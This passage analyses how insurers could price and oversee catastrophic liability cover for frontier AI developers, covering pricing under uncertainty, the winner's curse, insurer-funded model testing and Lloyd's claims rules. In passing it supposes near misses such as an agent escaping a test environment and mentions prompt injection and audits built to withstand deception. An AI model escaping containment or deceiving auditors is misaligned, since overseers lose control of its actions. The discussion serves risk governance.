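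The developer would pay $84.8m a year for an expected recovery of $4.8m. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford premiums for catastrophe cover, and they surely could, but at that price the richest might sensibly decline the top layer.

### Substitutes for a loss history

Insurers can use scenarios to estimate the size of a loss, but not its probability. An underwriter might imagine that criminals get around a model's safeguards and use it to shut down a payment network, then estimate how many businesses would stop trading, for how long, and how much of the damage a court would make the developer pay for. Even for cyber risk, where insurers have decades of practice, the size of a loss remains uncertain. Trout lists published estimates of a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States that range from $23.8bn of insured losses to $1.1tn of economic losses over five years. Much of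 the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Trout suggests that the remaining differences may be no more than a factor of ten, but that is still the difference between a $150m loss, which reaches only the primary layer, and a $1.5bn loss, which uses up the whole tower.

Losses from other technologies can at least keep scenarios realistic. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, uses cyber claims, reports on software failures and databases of AI incidents to check the size of its assumed losses, but not to estimate how often agents will fail. This seems right, because telling a million customers about a data breach costs much the same whether a hacker or an agent caused it, but the number of attacks by human hackers is a poor guide to the number of accidents with agents.

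An insurer can ask experts to estimate the probability of a loss. In a formal expert elicitation, specialists give their estimates separately, and the organisers may first test them on questions with known answers in order to give less weight to the overconfident. The organisers then have to combine the estimates. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a loss above $100m at 0.5% and another puts it at 8%, the ordinary average is 4.25%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 2%. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean more than doubles the expected loss on every layer. Another problem is that most of the people qualified to give estimates work for the developers, as Trout observes of AI expertise generally.

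Near misses offer a larger sample than losses. Suppose a developer records twenty serious near misses a year, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but does little damage. If one in a thousand would have gone on to cause a loss above $100m, the yearly chance of such a loss is 2%. The developer can count its near misses but has to guess that fraction. The trend is more useful than the level, because a sudden doubling is a warning whatever the right fraction is. Insurers should be careful about raising the price in response, since a developer that looks harder for near misses will find more of them. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Developers would not be charged more for what they reported to it, but insurers could not use it to compare two developers.

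Insurers can also use tests of the model to set the price, whether or not they make those tests a condition of cover. Unlike past claims, these tests measure the system now on sale. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability with performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails in expected conditions. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, would help to estimate how severe a failure could be.

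Safety tests are much better at measuring common failures than rare ones. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. But a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail nearly a million times a day. Red teaming has a similar weakness. It can prove that a danger exists, but testers who find nothing may simply have run out of time. Tests are therefore more likely to show which of two developers is safer than whether either should be charged a premium rate of 2% or 0.2%.

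A good result should still earn a discount. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reviews, and cyber insurers by up to 25% for good security. In the example, taking 40% off the expected loss would save the developer $1.9m of its $84.8m premium, too little to have much influence on its safety decisions. Taking 40% off the whole premium would save it $34m. To justify the larger discount, insurers would have to believe that insuring a safer developer also requires less capital, and their regulators and reinsurers would have to agree.

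### How insurers priced earlier unfamiliar risks

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report from the 1970s had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Nuclear insurers may have been right partly by accident. A premium covers the expected loss, the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty, so reading it as a pure probability overstates the risk the insurer estimated. In the example, the top layer's price of $49.6m would imply an 8% yearly chance of losing the whole $600m, but the model behind it gives only a 0.4% chance of the layer paying anything. Nuclear insurers also kept their exposure small. Trout reports that the maximum cover they offer has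 barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* notes that before September 2001 insurers neither priced terrorism risk nor excluded it from standard commercial policies, despite the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5bn, and they then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, though the danger to the airport can hardly have risen as much. Insurers are now in a similar position to the one before September 2001 with silent AI cover, where policies neither price AI risk nor exclude it.

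Life insurers had long used epidemic models and held capital against a rise in deaths, and they came through the covid pandemic fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Cyber insurers started with low limits and many exclusions, then expanded coverage as claims came in. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3bn, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Their losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to criminals exploiting the rush to remote work during the pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. That is reasonable for ordinary attacks, but most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude catastrophes, so insurers'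 profits are weak evidence that they could price the worst attacks.

Insurers could not price the example tower by starting small and waiting for claims, because with a 2% chance of a loss each year, the first loss would take fifty years on average. In the meantime, an insurer might underprice the cover to win business and gather data, as Trout says insurers sometimes do in new markets. Underwriters may also be tempted to underprice when claims arrive years after the policy is sold, because they can collect the premium now and leave the losses to their successors.

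Trout draws a distinction from all four histories between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Insurers did well when they knew that a risk existed but were unsure of its size, and badly when it had not occurred to them. This distinction is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Insurers know that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they also knew about terrorism before 2001 and still failed to imagine an attack on the scale of September 11. The practical lesson for AI is to keep searching for new ways in which a model could cause harm, since setting even a crude price for a recognised danger is likely to be better than charging nothing for it.

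### What underwriters charge for not knowing

Experiments give a rough idea of how much uncertainty adds to a price. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros surveyed underwriters about hypothetical risks, including a leaking underground storage tank. The best estimate was always a 1% chance of a $1m loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. The underwriters gave premiums that were supposed to exclude expenses and profit.

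| What the underwriters knew | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Probability and size of loss both well established | $17,500 |
| Size uncertain | $24,400 |
| Probability disputed by experts | $27,000 |
| Both uncertain | $32,300 |

When asked to price a 1% risk that would strike 100,000 policies at once or not at all, the typical actuary charged slightly more than the expected loss if the probability was well established, but eleven times the expected loss if it was ambiguous. Catastrophic AI liability also combines an ambiguous probability with losses that arrive together. Only about 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the question, however, so the exact multiple is not reliable.

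A later experiment produced a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price floods, hurricanes and house fires. They set lower premiums when two advisers agreed that the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss was 1% than when the advisers gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or when one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Ambiguity raised the average premium by 25% to 30%.

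Part of that increase may come from averaging. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two figures would charge 25% more even if ambiguity did not concern it. (The paper's correction for this uses an expected loss of $1,125, but the average gives $1,250.) Median premiums rose by at least 50%, however, which is more than averaging can explain. Premiums did not differ consistently between cases where the experts disagreed and cases where they agreed on a range. When the experts disagreed, premiums were higher for floods and hurricanes, though not by a statistically significant amount, and lower for fires.

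The same caution can enter the price more than once. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an actuary who recommends a premium to an underwriter, who may then consult a reinsurer. If each adds a margin for uncertainty without knowing what the others have added, the margins multiply. In the storage-tank survey, uncertainty raised the underwriters' price by a factor of about 1.85. If two people each applied that factor, the price would rise by a factor of about 3.4. The developer's broker could ask the lead to list every margin for uncertainty in its price, including any added by its reinsurers.

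Reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably accept an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing something important or could not tell how good their information was. A frontier developer can do little about disagreement among experts, but it can decide how much to show its insurers. If it withholds its test results to protect its secrets, insurers may refuse cover altogether instead of charging more.

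### The winner's curse

Because of the winner's curse, the quotation that wins the lead is likely to be too low. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, illustrates the possible size of the effect with an imaginary auction. Three people bid for a picture worth £63m without knowing its value, and each is equally likely to bid £62m, £63m or £64m. The highest bid wins, so the winner overpays 70% of the time. This rises to 87% with five bidders, or to 78% with three bidders whose guesses range from £61m to £65m.

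In insurance, by contrast, the lowest bid wins, so the winner's curse is that the winning insurer tends to have underestimated the loss. Suppose three insurers compete to lead a layer of the example tower, and the true value of *a* is 1. Each is equally likely to believe that it is 0.7, 1 or 1.5, and quotes accordingly. On average, the winner underestimates the primary layer's expected loss by about 10% and the top layer's by about 41%, because the insurers' estimates differ most at the top.

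Disagreement about how much capital to hold could cause a larger pricing mistake than disagreement about expected loss. Suppose one insurer would hold 60 cents for each dollar of the top layer, another 40 cents and a third 20 cents. If capital costs 8%, their capital costs are $28.8m, $19.2m and $9.6m. The third will probably win the contract, because differences of $1m or $2m in expected loss are too small to close the gap. It may have a well-diversified business, or it may have failed to notice how many of its other policies the same AI failure would hit, in which case the developer will have bought its cover from the insurer least able to pay.

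To allow for the winner's curse in the working party's auction, each of the three bidders should cut its bid by £0.7m. Trout suggests that the extra charge insurers make for uncertainty is probably a rule of thumb for the same purpose. If so, the charge a developer might complain about is partly a defence against underpricing. That defence can weaken when insurers are short of business. In 2016, after ten years of falling prices in the London market, the Bank of England's David Rule warned insurers about "the winner's curse of underpricing" (Insurance Journal, *Stop Cutting Prices, Bank of England Warns Insurers*, 2016).

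More competition to be the lead insurer would help the developer negotiate, but it would also make it more likely that the winner had seriously underpriced the risk. The developer may not mind at first, because it pays less and the insurers bear the loss if the price was too low. But an insurer that discovers its mistake can raise the price steeply or withdraw at the next renewal, and one that discovers it after a catastrophe may be unable to pay in full.

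### Whether followers correct the price

Followers could correct a lead's underpricing by refusing to join. Suppose the lead takes 20% of the top layer at a price that assumes the lighter tail, *a* = 1.5. Each follower would write 10%, so the broker needs eight. If followers make their own estimates of *a*, with the same three values equally likely, only a third will accept the price. A broker who can approach twelve followers will find about four, fill 60% of the layer, and have to go back to the lead for a higher price, while one who can approach twenty-four will find eight and fill the layer at the original price.

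In the larger market, the price is still wrong even though every follower has checked it. The eight that joined made the same mistake as the lead, and the sixteen that saw the mistake declined. Careful followers can therefore correct a price only when the broker has few other insurers to ask. That is likely to be true of catastrophic AI liability for some years, so the shortage of insurers that makes cover expensive may also allow refusals to correct the price.

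If followers copy the lead, all twelve accept and the mistake goes unnoticed. The Lloyd's Market Association's study suggests that real followers fall somewhere between copying the lead and checking for themselves. Even separate checks would not be fully independent if all the insurers bought the same catastrophe model, a problem that *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019) calls risk model homogeneity. AI risk has so few specialists that insurers might well end up using only one or two models.

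A better method would be to collect the followers' opinions before they see the lead's price. The broker could ask each follower for a sealed estimate of the layer's expected loss and of the capital it would hold, then show the lead the average. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party reports that in surveys of actuaries' predictions, the average consistently did better than most individual predictions. A lead whose own figure was a third of the average could find out why before committing itself. Brokers have little reason to suggest this because their client wants a low price, so the followers would probably have to demand it.

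## Inspecting the developer and sharing the cost

Insurers in some industries try to prevent the accidents they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the operators of nuclear power stations, employs its own engineers and inspects plants regularly, as Trout describes. A frontier developer's insurers could do something similar, since a higher premium does not fix a flaw in a model. They would have to persuade the developer to let inspectors in, and then agree among themselves who should pay for the inspections.

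### What insurers can do, and what they need to see

An insurer can test the developer's models before it offers cover, or hire specialists to do so. The results help it set a price, and they reveal flaws the developer can fix before a release. The insurer can then make cover conditional on certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could insist on defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads.

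During the policy year, the insurer can monitor the developer and offer a premium credit for safer practices. Insurers can also jointly fund safety research. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades, according to CSIS. If nothing else works, an insurer can refuse to provide or renew cover.

These measures need different kinds of access. For a frontier developer, they would probably be as follows.

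| What the insurer does | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Tests models before cover | Early access to each model, with its safeguards on and off; the developer's own test results; time with the researchers who ran them |
| Sets conditions | Release and security records; interviews with the staff responsible |
| Monitors during the year | Incident reports, logs of what agents did, and notice of new models |
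| Gives premium credits | Results measured in the same way at every developer |
| Funds safety research | Access for outside researchers, and permission to publish what they find |
| Refuses cover | No cooperation, although a refusal based on guesswork teaches the developer nothing |

Outside testers rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The Decoder reports that the lowest level roughly matches current practice, with some outside testing and restricted access, while the highest would be reliable enough to support treaties between countries. An insurer with $15.4m at stake would need something in between. It doesn't need evidence fit for a treaty, but a tester who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot find out whether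 the developer's staff would notice an agent escaping from a test environment.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous level of capability, or when the developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. These moments are unlikely to coincide with the annual renewal on 1 January, so a policy could require an outside assessment before any major release. The Forum also stresses that outsiders complement a company's own safety staff and cannot replace them. This view is in developers' interests, but it is probably true.

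Developers have good reasons to limit access. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, weighs the kinds of access that outside evaluators might receive against the risks of granting them. An attacker who broke into a tester's computers might learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, so one team that reports to all the insurers in a developer's tower would be safer than a separate team for each. It would also be cheaper, and there may not be enough testers for separate teams. Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch of AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit auditing institute, says that finding enough qualified auditors is one of the difficulties.

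A developer is harder for insurers to monitor than its customers are. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with the companies that provide models, since these companies can see how a policyholder uses AI. When the policyholder is itself the model provider, the insurer has no such independent source of information and has to rely on the developer's own logs.

Underwriters may also be too easily satisfied. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that many underwriters haven't looked closely.

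The leverage an insurer gains by refusing cover depends on how badly the customer needs it. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil in 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for the tankers that carried it. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. Frontier developers face no equivalent requirement, and the richest can manage without insurance. CSIS describes insurers' present approach to AI as "regulating by withdrawal". A blanket exclusion does little for safety, because careful and careless companies both lose their cover.

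### Who would pay for a test

Suppose a testing programme costs $1m a year and helps the developer fix enough flaws to cut the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. With *a* = 1, the tower's expected loss falls from $4.80m to $3.60m, so the insurers together would spend $1m to save $1.20m. But the lead insurer holds only 15.4% of the primary layer, so it saves just $0.05m. If it paid for the testing alone, it would lose $0.95m a year, and the other insurers would receive almost all the benefit.

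The twelve primary insurers would lose money if they split the $1m inspection cost among themselves, because inspection saves their whole layer only $0.35m. The next table compares two ways of dividing the cost among all three layers.

| | Saving in expected loss | Cost if shared by expected loss | Cost if shared by premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary layer | $0.35m | $0.29m | $0.11m |
| Middle layer | $0.46m | $0.38m | $0.30m |
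| Top layer | $0.39m | $0.33m | $0.58m |
| Lead alone (15.4% of primary) | $0.05m | $0.04m | $0.02m |

Sharing the cost by premium is simpler, because everyone can see the premiums, and the charge would be only 1.2% of each. However, most of the top layer's premium pays for capital, so its insurers would contribute $0.58m to save $0.39m. Sharing by expected loss leaves every insurer slightly better off, if they agree on the expected loss. An insurer that assumed the lighter tail (*a* = 1.5) would put the saving for the whole tower at $0.70m and refuse to contribute.

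Savings on capital could change the insurers' decision about testing. If good test results persuaded them, their reinsurers and their regulators that 5% less capital would be safe, the insurers would save $4m of the $80m a year that capital costs them. They might therefore care more about whether a test convinces a regulator than about how many accidents it prevents.

If only the primary followers paid the lead a fee, they would have to pay $0.95m, or about 12% of their premium, to stop the lead losing money, and they would save only $0.29m. A consortium confined to the primary layer would also spend more than it saved by testing one developer, but it could do better with several. If it insured five similar developers and could test them all for $1.5m by reusing its methods, it would save $1.73m. That assumes rival developers would admit the same testers, who would have to keep each company's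 secrets from the others.

Dividing the cost across the layers solves the problem for only one year, because flaws that the developer has fixed stay fixed, and a new insurer can then offer a lower premium without having paid for any testing. Trout reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make this point about competitive insurance markets generally. Insurers could reduce the problem by selling policies that last several years, but few would want to commit for that long to covering models that nobody has built yet.

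A single specialist insurer would keep the whole $1.20m saving and lose less of it to competitors. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to support the view that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Trout also points to kidnap insurance, where scholars think the small number of insurers has helped the industry avoid encouraging more kidnaps.

But an insurer that carried the whole tower alone would lose the capital savings of a diversified group. If the group held 20 cents for each dollar of cover, it would save $64m a year, far more than the $0.20m that the specialist gains from testing. It therefore makes more sense to have one organisation inspect the developer and to spread the funding across many.

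A monopoly insurer can also have a perverse incentive to hold back safety. Where a victim has to prove negligence, courts tend to compare the developer's conduct with common practice in the industry. An insurer that covered every developer would want the worst of them to meet that standard. But, as Trout points out, it would have less interest in research that raised it, because the other developers would then look negligent. Strict liability would remove this problem.

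Legislators could instead require the testing. Every developer would pay for its own tests, and no insurer could win business by asking for fewer. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards. Developers could end up doing only the tests the law requires, and if they chose which organisation checked their systems, that organisation would have a reason to please them. The required tests would still give insurers a common set of results to start from.

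For the example developer, the quickest solution is probably a clause in all three policies that names one testing team and splits the team's bill according to an agreed estimate of expected loss. The Decoder reports that Brundage thinks insurers and investors could push developers into independent audits even without a law. Judging by the sums above, insurers could do so only if the broker included cost-sharing in the placement from the start.

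### Does insurance make policyholders safer?

Tort law is ambivalent about liability insurance, according to Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*. The law favours insurance because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay its victims, but insurance also brings moral hazard.

In the testing example, cutting the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter would save a solvent developer without insurance about $3.15m a year, counting losses only up to $20bn. Once the developer has bought the tower, its insurers get $1.20m of that saving and it keeps $1.95m. It should still be willing to pay for a $1m test, but it would no longer pay for a $2.5m test, which it would have bought without insurance, unless the insurers contributed.

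Sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers' safety work mostly repairs damage of this kind, which insurance itself has caused. They would not count even the developer's $100m retention as a safety measure because, they argue, a retention is just the uninsured part of a loss, and a developer with no insurance would bear the whole loss. Trout concedes that they have a point but thinks it is misleading, because even a small retention can have a large effect on behaviour.

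Trout's main reply is that insurance can reduce harm overall when the policyholder was already taking too little care. A developer that could pay nothing beyond its $100m retention would save only $0.5m from the test, so it would not buy the test with or without insurance. An overconfident developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% would value the same test at $0.32m. An insurer that put the chance at 2% would have more reason than either developer to insist on testing.

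Competition also leads developers to take too little care. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that developers are racing for a market that may reward only a few winners, and that rivals can copy much of their safety research. Each developer would also like the others to pay to prevent an accident that could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, who cannot punish a dangerous company by buying from someone else.

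That shows only that insurers could help. In Trout's analysis, whether they do depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into large commercial customers than into households, and more into losses that could threaten their own survival. Specialists do better than general insurers, as even Abraham and Schwarcz accept. Clear liability rules also matter, because without them an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents.

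Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce risk comes from underground fuel tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) examines what happened when Michigan stopped guaranteeing the cost of cleaning up leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%, because private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. According to a condensed version of the paper from the Cato Institute, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost an average of $125,000 each.

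However, the comparison is between two kinds of cover, so it shows that private insurance priced by risk worked better than a state guarantee, but not whether insured owners took more care than uninsured ones would have. Tanks are also easier to judge than frontier models, because there are thousands of them and their owners can replace a bad one with a standard product.

Other studies have mixed results. Trout cites research in which American drivers who volunteered for monitoring by their insurers became 30% safer, and other work that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Insurance against routine pollution sometimes seems to have made firms less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution seems to have made them safer. That pattern favours insuring AI catastrophes, although the risks of oil spills and leaking tanks are much better understood than those of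 frontier models.

Supporters also cite historical examples. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick, and to Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products. The three writers all work for AIUC, two of them as founders. Trout adds that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers clearly liable for injuries, and that serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%.

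Insurers surely helped in these cases, but it is hard to say how much, because factories also bought better machines during those years and nuclear plants also had a government regulator. A more modest precedent may be more useful for AI. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice. Deaths fell sharply and insurance became easier to buy. But the project needed a steady supply of claims, which catastrophic AI liability will not provide.

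Cyber insurance is the sceptics' best case. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, recall that in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The government hoped that insurers would work out which security measures were effective and reward companies for adopting them. The market grew, but insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires, in which a company could truthfully say it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security might pay the same premium as before.

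Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that cyber insurers settled for light assessments because brokers and clients wanted them and the insurers feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. Insurers therefore lost the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, and they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and to carry out audits and tests early.

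Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on some precautions to require. CSIS is more doubtful, even though it wants insurers to play a larger part in AI safety. It finds that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed the verification underwriters needed to control risk as well as price it. Better scanning is progress, but it started late, and a scanner that looks for weak network security would not find a dangerous capability inside a model.

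Schwarcz and Wolff take the surge in ransomware losses from 2019 to 2021 as evidence of how little insurers understood the risk, whereas Trout mostly blames the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

Trout's other reply is that even crude prices can restrain a company. If the premium rises with the scale on which a developer deploys its models, deploying them costs more, even if the insurer knows little about their safety. This could matter to a small developer. But the example tower's $84.8m premium is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing in an average year, so it would hardly slow a company of that size.

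Avraham and Porat (2023) suggest in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may deliberately preserve long-term risks, because nobody would buy insurance without them. In the example, a breakthrough that removed all danger would save the insurers $4.8m in expected losses but cost them $84.8m in premiums. However, most of that premium pays for capital that they could use to insure something else. An insurer might well be slow to announce that a danger had passed, but it has little reason to want a catastrophe that would use up its whole line.

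### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

Frontier AI insurance has few buyers, which should make inspection easier, because an insurer can examine five developers in far more detail than 10,000 delivery vans. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m get a disproportionate amount of attention. But dividing the risk among many insurers, which makes $1bn of cover possible, also gives each insurer less reason to look closely at the developer. The lead insurer in the example has a line of only $15.4m.

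The harm to outsiders could be enormous, so there is plenty of room for insurers to improve on the care that developers take. But insurers have no financial reason to reduce losses above the top of the tower. A safeguard that kept a $20bn disaster down to $2bn would save the example's insurers nothing, because they would pay their full $1bn either way. Someone other than the insurers would have to insist on such a safeguard, even though it would be among the most valuable to the public.

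Rapid change makes insurers' work harder, since a new model can make last year's tests obsolete. Trout points out that people can test a live AI system cheaply, whereas nobody can stress a working reactor to see when it fails. Such testing is useful for finding common flaws, but less so against criminals who change their methods. Trout accepts that insurers find deliberate misuse harder to prevent than accidents.

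Insurers are also less effective as regulators when claims are slow or rare. Rappaport (2016) found that liability insurers of American police could plausibly help regulate police violence, but not the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions. The difference came from the size of the claims and how long victims took to file them. A catastrophic AI claim would be large enough to get an insurer's attention, but the first one might come decades after the insurer started selling cover, so a careless developer could go unpunished for a long time.

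The most serious obstacle is probably that the developer knows more than its insurers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, argue that government regulators generally have no advantage in information and are not paid by results. Insurers at least lose money when they are wrong, but on frontier AI they may know no more than a well-staffed government agency. Trout hopes that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members. A subscription market has no such source of staff, so it depends on outside testers and on whatever access the developer grants.

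On their own, the insurers in the example tower would probably make sure that the developer followed ordinary security practices but do little to improve on them. They could achieve more if the law required testing and let them see the results, because the lead insurer would no longer have to pay for the tests or negotiate access. Insurers could then concentrate on conditions that a regulator would be slow to write, such as a fresh test whenever a new model passed an agreed level of capability.

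The insurers would also need a penalty they were willing to use. If the developer missed a test, doubling the retention to $200m until it completed the test would be better than cancelling the cover. After an accident, the developer would then pay up to $100m more of its own money, and the middle and top layers would still cover victims' claims. Cancellation would free the insurers from paying just when victims most needed the money, and would give the developer a strong reason to hide the missed test.

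## Deciding who controls a claim

After an accident, insurers have to decide whether the developer's policies cover it, whether to fight the victims in court and how much to offer them. The example developer's primary layer alone has twelve insurers. If each decided for itself, the victims' lawyers would have to negotiate with all twelve and wait for the slowest. Subscription markets therefore let one or two insurers decide for the rest. This works well within a layer, where every insurer pays a fixed share of the same sum, but it doesn't resolve disputes between layers, which could involve hundreds of millions of dollars on a catastrophic AI claim.

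### How one syndicate binds the others

When syndicates under different management share a policy, Lloyd's requires them to follow the Claims Lead Arrangements. The lead syndicate decides a standard claim alone. On a complex claim it needs the agreement of a second syndicate, which the slip usually names. The decision to pay the claim, reject it or go to court over it binds every other syndicate on the policy.

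A liability claim is normally classed as complex initially if someone is likely to claim £1m or more from the Lloyd's syndicates. (The threshold is £2m for damage to the policyholder's own property.) *Guidance on the Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements* (2023) defines "likely" as a chance of more than 50%, and bases the test on the amount claimed, even if the lead expects to pay far less. A smaller claim is complex if the policyholder and the syndicates are in dispute, if someone demands damages from the insurers beyond what the policy provides, or if a regulator accuses the insurers of breaking its rules. Any claim that went more than a few million dollars into the example tower would probably start with two decision-makers.

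The two syndicates handling a complex claim must keep reviewing whether the second adds anything, and return the claim to the lead alone if it does not. Lloyd's (2024) expects very few claims to stay complex from beginning to end. Returning a routine claim to the lead saves time, but on the first catastrophic AI claim the second syndicate would be the only insurer at Lloyd's with the power to stop the lead from making a mistake. Before signing the slip, followers could reasonably ask both syndicates to keep such a claim classified as complex until it closes.

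Followers have a right to information, including the sums the lead recommends setting aside and, on complex claims, outside experts' reports. The lead must consult them before making an ex gratia payment (one the insurers do not owe), paying to be released from the policy or agreeing to cancel it retrospectively. Followers with at least half of the Lloyd's share can also call a market meeting, and the lead must call one if it cannot agree with the second syndicate. Participants try to reach a consensus, but the rules do not provide for a vote.

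The lead must take reasonable care and act in the best interests of all the syndicates it decides for. If it is careless, it can owe them a combined maximum of £5m for one claim and £10m for all claims made in a year, according to Lloyd's *Limits of liability*. The limit for one claim was £2m until the end of 2023. At $1.30 to the pound, £5m is $6.5m, while the followers on the example's primary layer have $84.6m at stake. Some cap is necessary, since few insurers would lead without a fee if one error could cost them the whole layer. But the lead's own $15.4m share gives it a much stronger reason to be careful than its legal liability does.

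A lead that cannot act in everyone's best interests must step aside for the second syndicate. If the syndicates disagree about whether it has to, their senior staff have 14 days to resolve the matter before it goes to board members. If the board members cannot resolve it either, Lloyd's may ask a King's Counsel, a senior English barrister, for an opinion. All the syndicates can put their case in writing, and those the barrister disagrees with normally pay the fee. Lloyd's then makes the decision and need not follow the opinion. The process could easily go on past the deadline for a settlement offer that the victims leave open for 30 days.

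### Insurers outside Lloyd's

Insurance companies outside Lloyd's are not subject to these rules, according to slides from PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurers. Each company decides how to handle its own share unless it has agreed otherwise. If five of the eleven primary followers were such companies, the lead's decision would apply to 61.5% of the layer, and each of the five could still refuse to pay its $7.7m. A refusal might leave the layer unexhausted.

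The London market has a standard clause, the Single Claims Agreement Party clause, that lets one lead insurer bind every follower, whether at Lloyd's or elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the clause was expected to apply to as many as 80% of the market's claims. But it covers only simple claims of up to £250,000, so it would not apply to catastrophic AI liability.

A broker can instead ask each company to sign a follow clause, agreeing to accept another insurer's settlements. Mondaq's *Follow the lead clauses and whether a following underwriter is bound* describes a 2014 case in which an English court enforced such a clause strictly. Three Lloyd's syndicates insured half of a ship. Another insurer, Aigaion, covered 30% under a separate policy, in which it agreed to follow two of the syndicates. The syndicates agreed with the owner that damage to the ship came to $1.5m, and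 paid their half. Their agreement stated that it did not bind any other insurer. The judge still held that Aigaion had to follow the settlement and pay $450,000, because the syndicates could not cancel a promise that Aigaion had made to the shipowner.

The judge did not decide whether the syndicates owed Aigaion a duty of care. A company that signs a follow clause may therefore have to follow the decisions of an insurer that owes it no such duty, whereas a syndicate can claim up to £5m. The example developer should want a follow clause from every company on its slips, but the companies would be right to ask for a duty of care in return.

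### Why the layers disagree

Suppose victims of an accident sue the example developer and offer to settle for $350m. If the case goes to trial, there is a 40% chance the court awards them $1bn and a 60% chance it awards nothing. A trial therefore costs $400m on average, $50m more than the settlement. The figures below leave out defence costs and risk aversion, so each party prefers whichever option costs it less on average.

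| Who pays | Settlement | Trial, if the developer loses | Trial, on average | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100m | $100m | $40m | Trial |
| Primary layer | $100m | $100m | $40m | Trial |
| Middle layer | $150m | $300m | $120m | Trial |
| Top layer | – | $500m | $200m | Settlement |
| Total | $350m | $1bn | $400m | Settlement |

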